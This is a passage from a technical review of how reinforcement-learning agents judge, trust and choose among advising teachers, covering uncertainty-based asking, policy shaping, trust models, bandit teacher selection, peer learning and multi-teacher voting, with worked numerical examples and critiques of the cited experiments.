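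A learner that makes a separate random choice at every step may also rarely follow the teacher for many steps in a row. If it follows each recommendation with probability 0.5, it will follow ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts. In *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020) tested learners in a grid of rooms and pits, where the only reward was for reaching a distant goal within 50 steps. Learners that asked for advice at random moments, up to 5,000 times in total, did no better than learners with no advice, because they could not follow the teacher consistently enough to reach the goal.

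### Following advice where the learner is unsure

Instead of using a timetable, a learner can measure how well it knows its current state. The simplest measure is the number of visits, which da Silva, Glatt and Costa (2017), in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turn into a probability of asking for advice:

P(ask) = (1 + υ)^(−√n)

Here n is the number of visits and υ is a constant set to 0.5. The learner always asks in a new state. After 4 visits it asks 44% of the time, after 25 visits 13%, and after 100 visits 2%. Other agents answer with a probability that rises with their own experience of the state. If several answer, the learner follows the majority, and if nobody answers, it acts on its own.

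The researchers tested this in simulated robot soccer, where three attackers learned from scratch to score against the goalkeeper of a champion team. In the more successful version, an agent deciding whether to answer also considered the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values. From about episode 1,400 until training ended at episode 5,000, these attackers scored significantly more often than attackers without advice, and they used less than 40% of their advice budget. Attackers using an adapted version of Torrey and Taylor's rule, which considers only the gap in Q-values, did significantly worse than attackers without advice between roughly episodes 100 and 750. The advising agents were still learning, so their Q-values were a poor guide to which states mattered.

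Counting visits works only if the learner meets the same states repeatedly. In larger tasks, a learner can train one neural network to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. If the copy is inaccurate in a state, that state is probably new. The learner can also make small random changes to its own network and measure how much the Q-values in a state vary. If they vary a lot, it is unsure what to do there.

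All these measures describe only how little the learner knows, and the teacher may know even less. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castagna, 2025) therefore compares the uncertainty of teacher and learner. Several agents learn the same task without a fixed expert. They pick one agent as the source, for example the one with the lowest average uncertainty, and the others can then take experiences from it where it is much more confident than they are. The uncertainty estimate uses all four parts of an experience (state, action, reward and next state), so an agent can know a state well and still be unsure about one action in it.

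Castagna's agents share experiences rather than recommendations, but a learner could make the same comparison before following advice. In tests ranging from balancing a pole to managing shared taxis, the method matched or outperformed earlier transfer methods, with larger gains in the more complex tasks. The comparison should also help with what Castagna describes as outdated advice, which is useful at first but later keeps an improved learner from discovering better actions.

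Other methods mainly assess the teacher. In *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the teacher advises only in states that resemble its own training, and the learner accepts a shrinking fraction of that advice. As the learner improved, it reached more states that the teacher knew, so the teacher offered advice more often while the learner took it less often. For tasks that take many turns, *UOPD* (2026) uses the teacher's confidence in the learner's actions. When the teacher replaced a single action in which it had low confidence, the learner's later actions improved and it succeeded more often. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, advice helped significantly when the adviser's uncertainty was 0.4 or less, but not when it was 0.6 or more.

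However, a confident teacher can be wrong. The teacher with the strong motor may know the whole valley and still recommend something the learner's car cannot do. In *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), the teacher explains each recommendation by listing the features of the state that led to it. The learner rejects the advice if the explanation mentions a feature that its own environment lacks, or if its state contains a feature that the teacher's environment lacked. This method significantly improved learning in a simulated rescue mission where the teacher had trained without one of the features. If a teacher recommended accelerating because its turbocharger was ready, a learner without a turbocharger would reject the advice. But the learner would not detect that the teacher had a stronger motor if the description of the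 state left that out.

### When a settled learner stops asking

A learner's uncertainty falls with experience, even if its policy is poor. Ilhan and colleagues show why this matters when a teacher arrives late. A learner on its own may never find the goal, and its predictions may settle around a poor policy. By the time the teacher appears, the learner has visited the usual states many times and its Q-values are stable, so it seldom asks for advice. More similar experience would hardly change its estimates, but a better policy may still exist.

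They tested this in their grid, with a teacher that knew the shortest route but arrived only after 25,000 of the 100,000 training steps. Learners without advice usually settled on a poor policy, and those that relied on novelty or uncertainty tended to ignore the teacher when it arrived. Their remedy is to measure how new the advice is rather than how new the state is. The learner updates its measure of familiarity only in states where it has received advice, so a state it has visited a thousand times without advice still counts as new. This method had a clear advantage when the teacher arrived late and performed about as well as the best existing methods when the teacher was present from the start. In a small version of the game Breakout, for example, learners reached a final score of 97 with this method, 92 with ordinary novelty and 54 without advice, though the difference between the first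 two was not significant.

Asking all the time does not solve the problem. When the researchers raised the advice budget in the grid from 5,000 to 50,000, the performance of learners that asked at every step collapsed, because they seldom practised their own policy. The remedy also depends on the teacher being competent, as all the teachers in these tests were. A learner that already has a good policy would ask an incompetent teacher that arrived late just as readily, so it needs some other way to judge the answers.

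### Checking advice against the learner's own Q-values

An obvious way to judge a recommendation is to look up its Q-value:

1. The learner finds the Q-value of the recommended action and the highest Q-value in the state.
2. If the difference is within a chosen margin, it follows the advice.
3. Otherwise, it takes its own preferred action.

If a learner's Q-values are −130 for its preferred action and −138 for accelerating left, as advised, it would follow the advice with a margin of 10 but not with a margin of 5. A margin of zero makes the advice useless except for breaking ties, because the learner would otherwise follow only recommendations it already preferred.

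Early in training, the comparison leads the learner to reject good advice. Suppose all Q-values in Mountain Car start at 0, and the learner follows a good recommendation to accelerate left. It receives the usual reward of −1, so with α = 0.1 its Q-value for left falls to −0.1, while the untried actions stay at 0. Left now looks like the worst choice, although the other actions would have earned the same reward. The advice looks worse each time the learner follows it, until the learner has also tried the other actions or has reached the goal and learned the route's value.

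A wide margin lets the learner accept advice during this period, but later it lets a single recommendation from a poor teacher waste up to ten steps. The learner could narrow the margin as it gains experience, though it would need a measure of its own uncertainty. The rule works best for an experienced learner, which can recognise a terrible recommendation even from a teacher that is usually right. Groups of learners that advise one another also use versions of the rule, in which a trained critic scores each suggestion.

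### Multiplying the two opinions

The approach of Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, puts both opinions on the same scale. Applied to a recommendation, it has three steps:

1. For each action, the learner estimates the probability that it is the best one.
2. It multiplies this by the probability that the teacher would have given this advice if that action were the best.
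3. It divides the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

Suppose there are two actions, and the learner is 60% sure that A is better. A teacher that is right 80% of the time recommends B. The products are:

A: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

B: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

The probability that B is better is therefore 0.32/0.44, or 73%. If the teacher is right only 60% of the time, both products are 0.24, so the two actions are equally likely to be better. With two actions, the learner should switch whenever the teacher's reliability exceeds the learner's confidence in its own choice.

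This calculation assumes that exactly one of the actions is best, that the teacher is equally reliable whichever one it is, and that the learner knows this reliability. The learner's own 60% must also be accurate. The two must make errors independently, meaning that the teacher is no more likely to be wrong when the learner is wrong. If both misjudge the car's position because of the same faulty sensor, the learner will count one piece of evidence twice.

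With more than two actions, a less reliable teacher can change the learner's mind, because its errors are spread over several alternatives. Suppose the learner gives three actions probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% of being right. The teacher is right 60% of the time and otherwise equally likely to name either wrong action. If it recommends the second action, that action's probability rises from 30% to 56%.

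To obtain probabilities from Q-values, Griffith and colleagues use Bayesian Q-learning, in which the learner keeps a distribution for each Q-value instead of a single number. It draws many samples from these distributions and counts how often each action has the highest value. This turns a difference in reward into a probability, which the learner can combine with its trust in the teacher. For example, with only two actions and Q-values of −130 for right and −138 for left, a learner with little experience might have a standard deviation of 20 on each estimate. Right is then better with a probability of 61%. If a teacher with a reliability of 0.7 recommends left, the probability that left is better rises to 60%, and the learner should follow the advice. If long experience has reduced the standard deviations to 2, right is better with a probability of 99.8%, and the same advice leaves left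 at about 0.5%. The teacher's influence therefore fades without a preset schedule, and only where the learner has evidence. But the rule favours the action that is most likely to be best, even if that action would be disastrous in the cases where it is not the best.

The algorithm that Griffith and colleagues tested, called Advise, uses a slightly different signal. The teacher labels actions right or wrong after the learner has taken them. If an action has received Δ more "right" than "wrong" labels, and each label is correct with probability C, the probability that the action is optimal, judged from its own labels alone, is

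C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

The experiments compared Advise with three methods that turn a teacher's labels into rewards or values, using simulated teachers in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. The table shows the total reward over 300 episodes, scaled so that a learner without feedback scores 0 and the maximum is 1.

| Feedback | Pac-Man: Advise | Pac-Man: best rival | Frogger: Advise | Frogger: best rival |
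|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action labelled, all labels correct | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Every action labelled, 55% of labels correct | −0.01 | −0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 10% of actions labelled, all labels correct | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Half of actions labelled, 80% of labels correct | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Advise never did noticeably worse than learning without feedback. When only 55% of the labels were correct, Advise gained almost nothing from them, while one rival method fell to −2.87 in Pac-Man. Correct labels helped Advise even when the teacher labelled only one action in ten.

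But the researchers gave Advise the true value of C. When they set it to 0.55 instead of the true 0.8, the benefit almost disappeared. Setting it to 1 sped up learning in these games, but they warn that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare. They left estimating C during learning to later work, and Bayesian methods can do this.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that the teacher knows the right answer and that errors arise at random on the way to the learner. Under that assumption, repeated labels are independent evidence. With C = 0.8, one "right" label makes an action 80% likely to be optimal, two make it 94% and three 98%. But a teacher with a mistaken belief will repeat the same wrong label, and the learner will soon be almost certain that the label is correct.

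Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz later adapted the method to a harder setting in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*. They use a neural network to generalise feedback to states that the teacher has not labelled. In simulation, their algorithm matched or beat the alternatives on average. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) criticises reliance on simulated feedback, which leaves out human reactions such as frustration. Its method for spoken advice could outperform policy shaping, and the researchers also tried it with human participants.

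### Learning how far to trust the teacher

A learner can use a trust model instead of fixing the teacher's reliability in advance. *TIRL* (Rutard, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) combines a trust model and a model of the human teacher with an actor-critic agent, in which the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much reward to expect. The actor can then shift towards actions that turn out better than expected. The system learns from the environment's rewards and from several kinds of occasional teaching signals given by non-experts. It includes the trust model because inadequate signals can prevent the agent from learning the best policy.

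The researchers tested *TIRL* in a maze, using four setups with different simulated teachers, and reported that the trust model helped. This supports the basic idea, but simulated teachers make only the errors that someone has programmed, and people may err differently. Testing with simulated teachers is still common. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026), simulated advisers give advice half of the time and are right either always or 90% of the time.

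Scherf and colleagues also argue that a single reliability value is not enough, because a person may misunderstand only part of a task. Their algorithm, LUNAA, keeps a separate trust value for each piece of advice in each state. It uses three signs, each scored from 0 to 1:

- *Consistency* is the share of the last ten recommendations in the state that named the same action, rescaled so that 50% or less counts as 0 and 100% as 1.
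- *Retrospective optimality* compares the best total reward the learner has earned in an episode containing this advice with the rewards it has seen for other advice.
- *Behavioural cues* are the teacher's response time and facial movements, which may reveal that the teacher is unsure.

Trust is the lowest of the three scores. LUNAA rejects the advice with a probability of 1 minus trust, or with a probability that rises on a schedule, whichever is higher. For example, if a teacher has named the same action in eight of its last ten recommendations, consistency is 0.6. Even if the other two scores are perfect, LUNAA will reject that advice at least 40% of the time.

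In a small grid, a simulated teacher gave correct advice in every state except one. When its advice in that state varied among the wrong actions, a learner using the first two signs learned significantly faster than one using only a timetable, and faster than one without advice. When the teacher always recommended the same wrong action, those two signs gave no discernible advantage over the timetable. Adding behavioural cues restored the advantage, but the researchers had simulated a teacher that nearly always looked unsure when it was wrong. A teacher who is sincerely mistaken may look confident, and a software teacher has no facial expressions.

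Testing for consistency can also penalise a good teacher. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues point out that in a game against opponents who adapt, the best policy may be to vary one's actions, so a skilled adviser may recommend different moves in the same state. A confident teacher that repeats the same mistake passes every test except the comparison of rewards, which works only after the learner has disobeyed and found something better. A learner with a second teacher might notice that the two disagree before it has to try the alternative itself.

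## How can a learner find out which of several teachers to follow?

When two teachers recommend different actions, the learner knows that one of them is probably wrong, but not which. It can act on only one recommendation and sees only the result of that action, so it has to find out which teacher is better while taking their advice.

### Teachers as a bandit problem

Statisticians call choosing among teachers in this way a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after the slot machines nicknamed one-armed bandits. A gambler doesn't know the average payouts of several machines and can learn about each one only by playing it. Here, each teacher is a machine, and the payoff is how well the teacher's advice turns out.

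A learner that always follows the teacher with the best record can get stuck with the worse one. Suppose teacher A gives good advice 80% of the time and teacher B 60%, and the learner uses the beta model. The learner tries A first, happens to get bad advice, and lowers its trust in A from 0.5 to 0.33. It then turns to B, and its trust in B soon settles near 0.6. Unless B has a run of early failures, the learner never follows A again, so its trust in A stays at 0.33. This is the problem of *selective feedback*, in which a low estimate stops the learner from collecting the evidence that would correct it.

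The learner must therefore sometimes follow a teacher it doubts. It could do this at random, say 5% of the time, but *Thompson sampling* makes better use of the evidence. The learner draws one value from each teacher's beta distribution and follows the teacher with the highest draw. A's distribution is wide after one bad recommendation, and B's is narrow after 60 good and 40 bad ones. A's draw will be higher than B's about one time in six, so the learner will soon try A again. If A had a record of 10 good and 40 bad recommendations, its draw would almost never be higher than B's. *Upper confidence bound* (UCB) methods add a bonus to each teacher's average payoff and follow the teacher with the highest total. The bonus is large for teachers the learner has seldom followed.

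Trying out teachers can be risky and expensive. A bad recommendation wastes a few steps in a simulator, but it may destroy a physical robot. Teachers may also charge for their answers, and *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) weighs each teacher's price against how informative its answers are likely to be.

The learner has one advantage over the gambler. It can hear every teacher before it acts, so if two teachers recommend the same action, one trial tests both.

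### Teachers that change

The value of following a teacher changes over time when the teacher is still learning, or when the learner improves and needs different advice. If the learner follows a teacher that gets worse, bad results will eventually reveal the decline, although this takes a long time if the learner keeps all its old evidence. However, the learner won't discover that a teacher has improved while it is ignoring that teacher.

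*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) analyses two ways to discount old evidence. One gives older payoffs less weight, like the forgetting factor in the beta model, and the other counts only a window of the most recent payoffs. A learner's *regret* is the reward it loses compared with always making the best choice. If payoffs never change, the regret of a good rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices, T, because the rule tries inferior teachers less and less often. The paper proves that any rule that does this well with fixed payoffs must have a regret of at least the order of T/log T when payoffs can change abruptly, because it is slow to notice when an inferior teacher becomes the best. For 10,000 choices, log T is about 9 and T/log T is about 1,100.

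A window helps only if its length suits the rate of change, because a short window keeps discarding useful evidence and a long one retains misleading evidence from before the change. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) shows that, for a standard window method, no fixed length achieves the slowest possible growth of regret, even when payoffs change at most once.

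### Peer learning

In a group of beginners, every teacher keeps changing. In *Peer Learning*, Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023) trained such groups from scratch. The agents, called peers, all learn the same task, each in its own copy of the environment. At every step, an agent describes its state to the others, collects their recommended actions, adds its own choice, and follows one of them. After training, each agent acts alone.

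The agent keeps a trust value v for each peer, including itself, and chooses whom to follow with the *softmax* rule:

P(follow peer j) = exp(v_j / τ) / Σ exp(v_k / τ)

The sum runs over all peers k. Every peer has some chance of being selected, so the agent keeps getting evidence about all of them. The temperature τ controls how large that chance is. If two peers have trust values of −130 and −138, the agent follows the first 73% of the time when τ is 8, and 99.97% of the time when τ is 1. The method can lower τ during training, so that the agent explores its peers less as it learns about them.

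After following peer j, the agent updates its trust:

v_j ← (1 − α) v_j + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the agent would take there on its own. The expression in brackets is the agent's new estimate of its total future reward, so the agent can credit a peer for advice that leads to reward only later, provided the agent's own Q-values are reasonably accurate.

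Derstroff and colleagues set α, the learning rate for trust, to 0.99. This corresponds to a forgetting factor of 0.01, so the trust value reflects little more than the latest result. Trust therefore adapts immediately when a peer changes, but a single lucky or unlucky recommendation can overturn it.

It also depends heavily on where the agent happened to ask for advice. Suppose that in Mountain Car, in a state worth −120, a peer's good advice leads to a state worth −110. With γ = 1, the result is −111. Near the top of the hill, in a state worth −10, another peer's bad advice leads to a state worth −12, and the result is −13. The second peer ends up with far more trust, only because the agent asked it closer to the goal. The *advantage* variant corrects this by subtracting the value of what the agent would have done by itself:

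r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, own choice)

The good advice now scores +9 and the bad advice −3.

In another variant, all agents share one leaderboard, which holds a single trust value for each peer. Every agent that follows a peer's advice updates that peer's value, so agents gain evidence about peers they have not followed themselves. This reduces the problem of selective feedback. Sharing suits this setting because all the agents have the same task and body, so a peer that gives good advice to one is likely to give good advice to the others. A third method, the critic, scores each recommended action by the agent's own Q-value, regardless of who gave the advice, so a beginner may reject an expert's advice.

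### Did trust help?

The main experiments used groups of four peers, with an equal mix of the three methods and the advantage variant. In four of the tasks, an agent must make a simulated body walk or run. In the other two, the agent starts in the centre of a square grid, 21 or 27 squares wide, and must reach a random position on the border. The table shows the average reward over the whole training period, with standard deviations. This average reflects both how fast agents learned and how good they became.

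| Task | Learning alone | Following peers by trust | Following peers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,270 ± 247 | 9,014 ± 715 | 9,129 ± 504 |
| Walker2d | 1,558 ± 489 | 2,160 ± 346 | 1,970 ± 526 |
| Ant | 2,694 ± 660 | 2,459 ± 667 | 2,109 ± 632 |
| Hopper | 2,059 ± 666 | 2,123 ± 963 | 2,483 ± 87 |
| Room, 21 wide | 46 ± 16 | 72 ± 8 | 68 ± 10 |
| Room, 27 wide | 32 ± 13 | 58 ± 11 | 69 ± 11 |

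On these averages, agents that used trust to choose among peers beat agents learning alone in only two of the four movement tasks, Walker2d and Hopper, although Derstroff and colleagues describe peer learning as stronger in three. The difference in Hopper is tiny compared with the variation between runs, and single agents did slightly better in HalfCheetah and Ant. Advice clearly helped in Walker2d and in both rooms, but following peers at random helped about as much as using trust. In the larger room, random choice did better than trust by a margin that is probably not due to chance.

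A further comparison tested 13 combinations of the methods, with and without the advantage variant, and averaged their scores over the movement tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. Learning alone scored 59.7, and following peers at random scored 65.0. The combinations scored between 62.6 and 68.2, with a mean of 65.8, and four did worse than random choice. The advantage variant did not reliably improve scores, although it should measure advice more fairly. It lowered the score of individual trust values from 66.4 to 62.6. Each method was run only five times, so many of these differences may be noise.

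Most of the gain thus came from having peers at all. One likely reason is that other beginners suggest actions the agent would not have tried, so it sees more varied situations. But the timing of advice mattered. Agents that used up a limited budget of advice at the start, when their peers knew nothing either, scored only 248 in Walker2d and −2,222 in Ant, far below agents that learned alone.

The gain from trust is small when the peers give similarly good advice. Suppose the advice of four peers is worth 10, 10, 10 and 9. Choosing a peer at random averages 9.75, so perfect knowledge of the peers would add only 0.25. Trying out peers and acting on noisy trust values could easily lose more than that. If the fourth peer's advice is instead worth −50, random choice averages −5, and perfect knowledge would add 15.

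### One adversarial peer

Derstroff and colleagues tested that second situation in the room task by adding a peer that always recommended moving away from the goal. Agents receive a reward only when they reach the goal, so this advice earned the same immediate reward as good advice, which was zero. Researchers design some poisoning attacks this way. An agent that judged its peers by immediate reward could not have told them apart, but the trust update also includes the value of the next state, which is lower when the agent has moved away from the goal.

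Here, selecting advice by trust improved performance substantially. Even with the adversary, the group outperformed an agent learning alone. In another test, two learners trained alongside an expert and a novice, neither of which was still learning. The learners mostly followed the expert and avoided the novice, and they shifted their reliance away from the expert when another agent overtook it. The method can therefore rank teachers when they differ enough, which is also when ranking them is worth the effort.

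However, the agent has to know something about the task before it can recognise an adversary. At the start of training, its Q-values are the same near the goal and far from it, so good and bad advice look equally useful. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) analyses a similar dependence in systems that use several experts' preferences to estimate both the rewards and how much to trust each expert. The trust updates become informative only once the estimated rewards point in the right direction. If the estimates pointed the opposite way, the system would trust adversarial experts and distrust reliable ones.

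### Rating teachers state by state

A single trust value per teacher cannot represent a teacher that knows only part of the task. Li, Wei and Kudenko (2019), in *Two-level Q-learning*, therefore give each teacher a separate rating in every state. The learner keeps one table of ratings for teachers, in which it also appears itself, and an ordinary table of Q-values for actions. At each step:

1. It usually picks the teacher with the highest rating in the state, and occasionally a random one.
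2. It takes the recommended action and updates that action's Q-value.
3. It copies the new Q-value into the rating of every teacher that recommended the action.
4. It sets its own rating to the highest Q-value in the state.

The third step spreads the evidence from one trial over all the teachers that agreed.

Li and colleagues tested the method in a maze of 30 by 10 squares, divided into three areas. Each of three experts knew one area, where its recorded moves were optimal 90% of the time, and moved randomly elsewhere. The learner did not know which expert knew which area. It learned faster than a learner without advice, and faster than one that chose among conflicting suggestions at random, weighted by how many experts supported each. Its performance improved as the researchers added experts, although this also meant more conflicting advice.

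Early in training, the method can underrate a good teacher. A teacher's new rating is the Q-value of one action, while the learner's own rating is the highest Q-value of any action and so is always at least as high. In Mountain Car with initial Q-values of 0, even good advice would therefore push the teacher's rating below the learner's own, just as good advice looks bad when a beginner checks it against its own Q-values. This could not happen in the same way in the maze, because ordinary steps there earned 0.

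The researchers behind ADMIRAL-DM, the method with fading advice, revised this approach for several learners acting in the same environment. Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the ratings depend too much on the learner's own early policy. A rating in the older method estimates what happens if the learner takes the advice once and then acts by itself. They instead estimate what happens if it follows the same teacher from then on:

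rating(s, teacher) ← rating(s, teacher) + α [ r + γ rating(s′, teacher) − rating(s, teacher) ]

The full formula also takes the other agents' actions into account. An appendix to *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* contains a small example. An agent must move right twice to reach a goal with a reward of +1, and moving down from either square gives a reward of -1. One teacher always recommends right, while the other recommends right or down with equal probability. After five steps, the agent has reached the goal once and has once followed the second teacher's advice to move down from the second square. Both teachers have recommended only right in the first square, so the older method rates them equally there, at 0.0171. The new method rates the first teacher at 0.0171 but the second at 0.0072, because it also counts the second teacher's bad advice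 in the next square.

Looking ahead in this way can also undervalue a specialist. In the maze, an expert on the first area gives random advice in the rest, so following it to the end would go badly. A mediocre teacher that knew the whole maze might get a higher rating in the first area, even though the best plan would be to follow the specialist there and then switch teachers.

Ratings are unreliable in states that the learner has seldom visited, so Subramanian and colleagues add a vote that gives the majority most influence at first and the best-rated teacher most influence later. An action's score is the highest rating among the teachers that recommend it, plus the sum of its other supporters' ratings divided by the number of visits to the state. Suppose a teacher with a rating of 10 recommends left, and teachers with ratings of 7 and 6 recommend right. Right wins by 13 to 10 on the first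 visit, but left wins by 10 to 7.6 on the tenth.

This rule works as intended only if the ratings are positive. In Mountain Car they would all be negative, so each extra teacher supporting an action would lower its score. On the first visit, an action supported by two teachers rated −120 and −130 would score −250 and lose to an action supported by a single teacher rated −140.

The learner explores teachers separately from actions. When it takes advice, it usually follows the vote but sometimes follows a random teacher. The share of steps on which it takes advice falls to zero during training.

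### Guarantees and tests

Subramanian and colleagues prove the same kind of convergence as for ADMIRAL-DM. It again holds even with the worst teachers, because the advice eventually stops. They also bound the time convergence takes, but the teachers affect these bounds only by changing how long it takes to try every combination of state and actions. The theorems therefore do not show that the learner finds the best teacher or that good teachers speed up learning.

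The evidence for that comes from seven experiments with four teachers each, repeated 30 times. In the first, a two-player game of Pommerman, one teacher knew all the necessary skills, two knew fewer, and one gave random advice. After 50,000 training games, the learner won more test games without its teachers than any of the five older algorithms did. It also scored above the best teacher, though not significantly. The learner again beat the older algorithms in versions of the game where each teacher knew a different skill, or where no teacher knew how to seek out and kill the opponent. When all the teachers lacked that skill but some knew more than others, the learner significantly outperformed even the best of them, so it must have acquired some skills by itself. In a harder team version, it did not surpass the best teacher.

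Some of the older algorithms used for comparison were weak competitors. Two of the five were designed for a single teacher, and the researchers had them choose among conflicting suggestions at random, weighted by the number of supporters. Another used no teachers. Comparing the method's parts is more informative. Adding the new ratings to the older two-level algorithm brought the largest gain when the teachers differed in quality. The vote helped only slightly when each teacher had a different skill, since such teachers seldom agree. The learner also followed the best teacher more and the random one less than learners using the other algorithms did.

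The proofs assume that teachers never change. In two further tests in *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, the teachers kept learning, and the learners did significantly better than with fixed teachers. But none of these teachers got worse. In another test, learners did better with more teachers, up to four, but each added teacher was better than the last, so the test does not show whether more teachers of the same quality would help.

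### Combining teachers by vote

A learner can also take a vote among its teachers instead of rating them. In *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor, 2016), the learner asks every teacher for advice only the first time it reaches a state, and stores the most popular action. The stored actions form a "grand teacher". In each training round, the learner mixes the grand teacher's policy with its own, giving the grand teacher a share β that shrinks over time. After each round, the learner recalculates its own policy with an existing learning algorithm, REGAL.C.

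Voting corrects mistakes if most teachers are right and their errors are independent. With two possible actions and three teachers that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. Voting also wastes the knowledge of specialists. If only one teacher in ten knows a part of the maze, the other nine can outvote it there, and the learner never finds out who was right.

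Zhan and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret, which multiplies the bound for REGAL.C without advice by

1 − β + ρβ

Here ρ is the grand teacher's regret divided by the regret of REGAL.C alone. With β = 0.5, an optimal teacher (ρ = 0) halves the bound, while a teacher with three times the learner's regret doubles it. Advice is harmful when ρ is greater than 1, a result known as *negative transfer*. This can happen even with a good teacher if the learner would do even better alone.

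The theorem guarantees little benefit with the settings used in the experiments. It defines β as the smallest share that the grand teacher has in any round. The share halved in each of ten rounds, so β was about 0.001, and even an optimal teacher would lower the bound by only 0.1%. A higher upper bound also does not prove that bad teachers do harm.

The experiments covered two grid puzzles and a task in which the agent must choose the right action in each of a long row of states. With ten optimal teachers, the learner performed optimally from the start. With ten random teachers, or ten that always recommended the worst action, it learned more slowly than without advice but still reached the best policy. An earlier method by Azar and colleagues, which can only choose among the given policies, learned nothing from very poor teachers. But each group contained only one kind of teacher, so these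 tests do not show how well a vote combines good and bad teachers.

### Staying with one teacher

Switching between teachers can be harmful even if all of them are good. *AC-Teach* (Kurenkov, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2019) uses a task in which an agent has to visit the four corners of a square in a given order. Each of four teachers guides it towards one corner. An agent that alternates between teachers for opposite corners stays near the middle, although each piece of advice would be useful if the agent kept following it.

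AC-Teach uses a neural network, the critic, to estimate the value of each teacher's recommended action and of the learner's own choice. It keeps no record of the teachers themselves. It switches off random parts of the network for each estimate, and the variation between estimates shows how uncertain the critic is. This allows a form of Thompson sampling. If the result favours a different teacher from the one followed in the previous step, the learner switches only when the new action is sufficiently likely to be better. The required probability falls the longer the learner follows the same teacher, which prevents it from staying with that teacher indefinitely.

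The critic evaluates actions, so every trial also improves its evaluation of other teachers' advice, and the learner can assess a new teacher immediately. But like any check against the learner's own values, this works badly until the critic has learned something. Committing to one teacher reduces the damage until then.

Kurenkov and colleagues tested AC-Teach with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube and place it on a target. One teacher knew how to pick and another how to place. AC-Teach learned faster and performed better than an agent that chose teachers at random, which fits the idea that choosing between teachers helps when they differ sharply. With only the picking teacher, whose actions were somewhat noisy, AC-Teach also learned to place the cube, while none of the alternatives learned the task. Adding one, two or four teachers that gave random advice reduced AC-Teach's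 performance, but it still did better than the alternatives.

### A preference for low-reward teachers?

In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) report that learners overwhelmingly chose the teacher with the lowest reward. They explain this as an emergent preference for caution and suggest that it could make robots safer.

They trained five teachers to reach the same corner of a 10-by-10 grid, each with different rewards:

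| Teacher | Reward at the goal | Reward per step | Share of selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0, "high reward" | 100 | −0.1 | 1.49% |
| T1, "low penalty" | 10 | −0.01 | 5.35% for T1 to T3 together |
| T2, "balanced" | 10 | −0.1 | |
| T3, "high penalty" | 10 | −1 | |
| T4, "conservative" | 5 | −0.05 | 93.16% |

The learner always selected the teacher with the highest running total of past rewards. The experiment covered 25 combinations of how often the teacher was available and how often its advice was correct, with 50 runs of each. T4 was the favourite in 24 of the 25 combinations.

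Mesto and Cruz argue that learners often fail at first, so teachers with small step penalties build up better totals. The learners then choose these teachers more often, which increases the teachers' lead. Mesto and Cruz also compare the result to investors accepting lower returns for less risk.

The paper's reward table contradicts the first part of this explanation. T1 has a smaller step penalty and a larger goal reward than T4, so by this reasoning the learners should have preferred T1. After 100 steps without reaching the goal, T1's total would be −1 and T4's −5. If the learner reached the goal after 20 steps, T1's total would be 9.8 and T4's 4.

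There is also little reason to call T4 conservative. Its rewards are half of T2's, and halving all rewards does not change which policy is best. All five reward schemes favour the shortest route to the goal, and moves in this grid always have the intended effect, so a cautious teacher has no risky shortcut to avoid. The teachers could differ only because their training was imperfect. They also started from different squares and explored at different rates, from 10% to 30% of their moves. Either difference might have made T4's advice better, regardless of its rewards.

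The selection rule is another possible explanation. The learner never deliberately tries a teacher with a lower total, so early luck can decide which teacher it follows. Suppose its first attempt earns 9 with one teacher and −10 with another. It will not return to the second teacher until the first one's total drops below −10, even if the second is better. This is another case of selective feedback, and it can produce a fixed preference in a learner that is not averse to risk.

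In their other experiment, the goal moved every ten episodes, and the software selected the teacher trained for the nearest goal. Learners reached the goal 85% of the time with fully available and accurate teachers, compared with 18% without teachers. This shows the value of having the right teacher, but the learners did not have to identify it. To test whether a learner really prefers one teacher, researchers could train all the teachers from the same squares with the same amount of exploration, then have the learner try each one repeatedly before comparing average rewards on the learner's own scale.

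## How can a learner infer a hidden, changing reliability, and when should it ask?

A learner that rates teachers by results learns nothing about the advice it rejects. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, avoid this problem by treating the teacher's reliability as a hidden fact about the world, so every recommendation is evidence about it, whether or not the learner follows the recommendation. Their learner can also give up some reward to ask for advice when it expects to gain more from the answer. But it has a large advantage over the learners in earlier sections, because it already knows the rules of its task and plans with them instead of learning Q-values by trial and error.

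### Acting on a belief

In Mountain Car, the learner always knows its position and velocity, but in other tasks it can't observe the full state. In Tag, one of the two test problems in *Learning to Trust*, the learner chases an opponent around a grid but sees it only when both are in the same square. The opponent usually moves away. The learner loses 1 point for each move, gains 10 for a successful tag, and loses 10 for an attempt in the wrong square.

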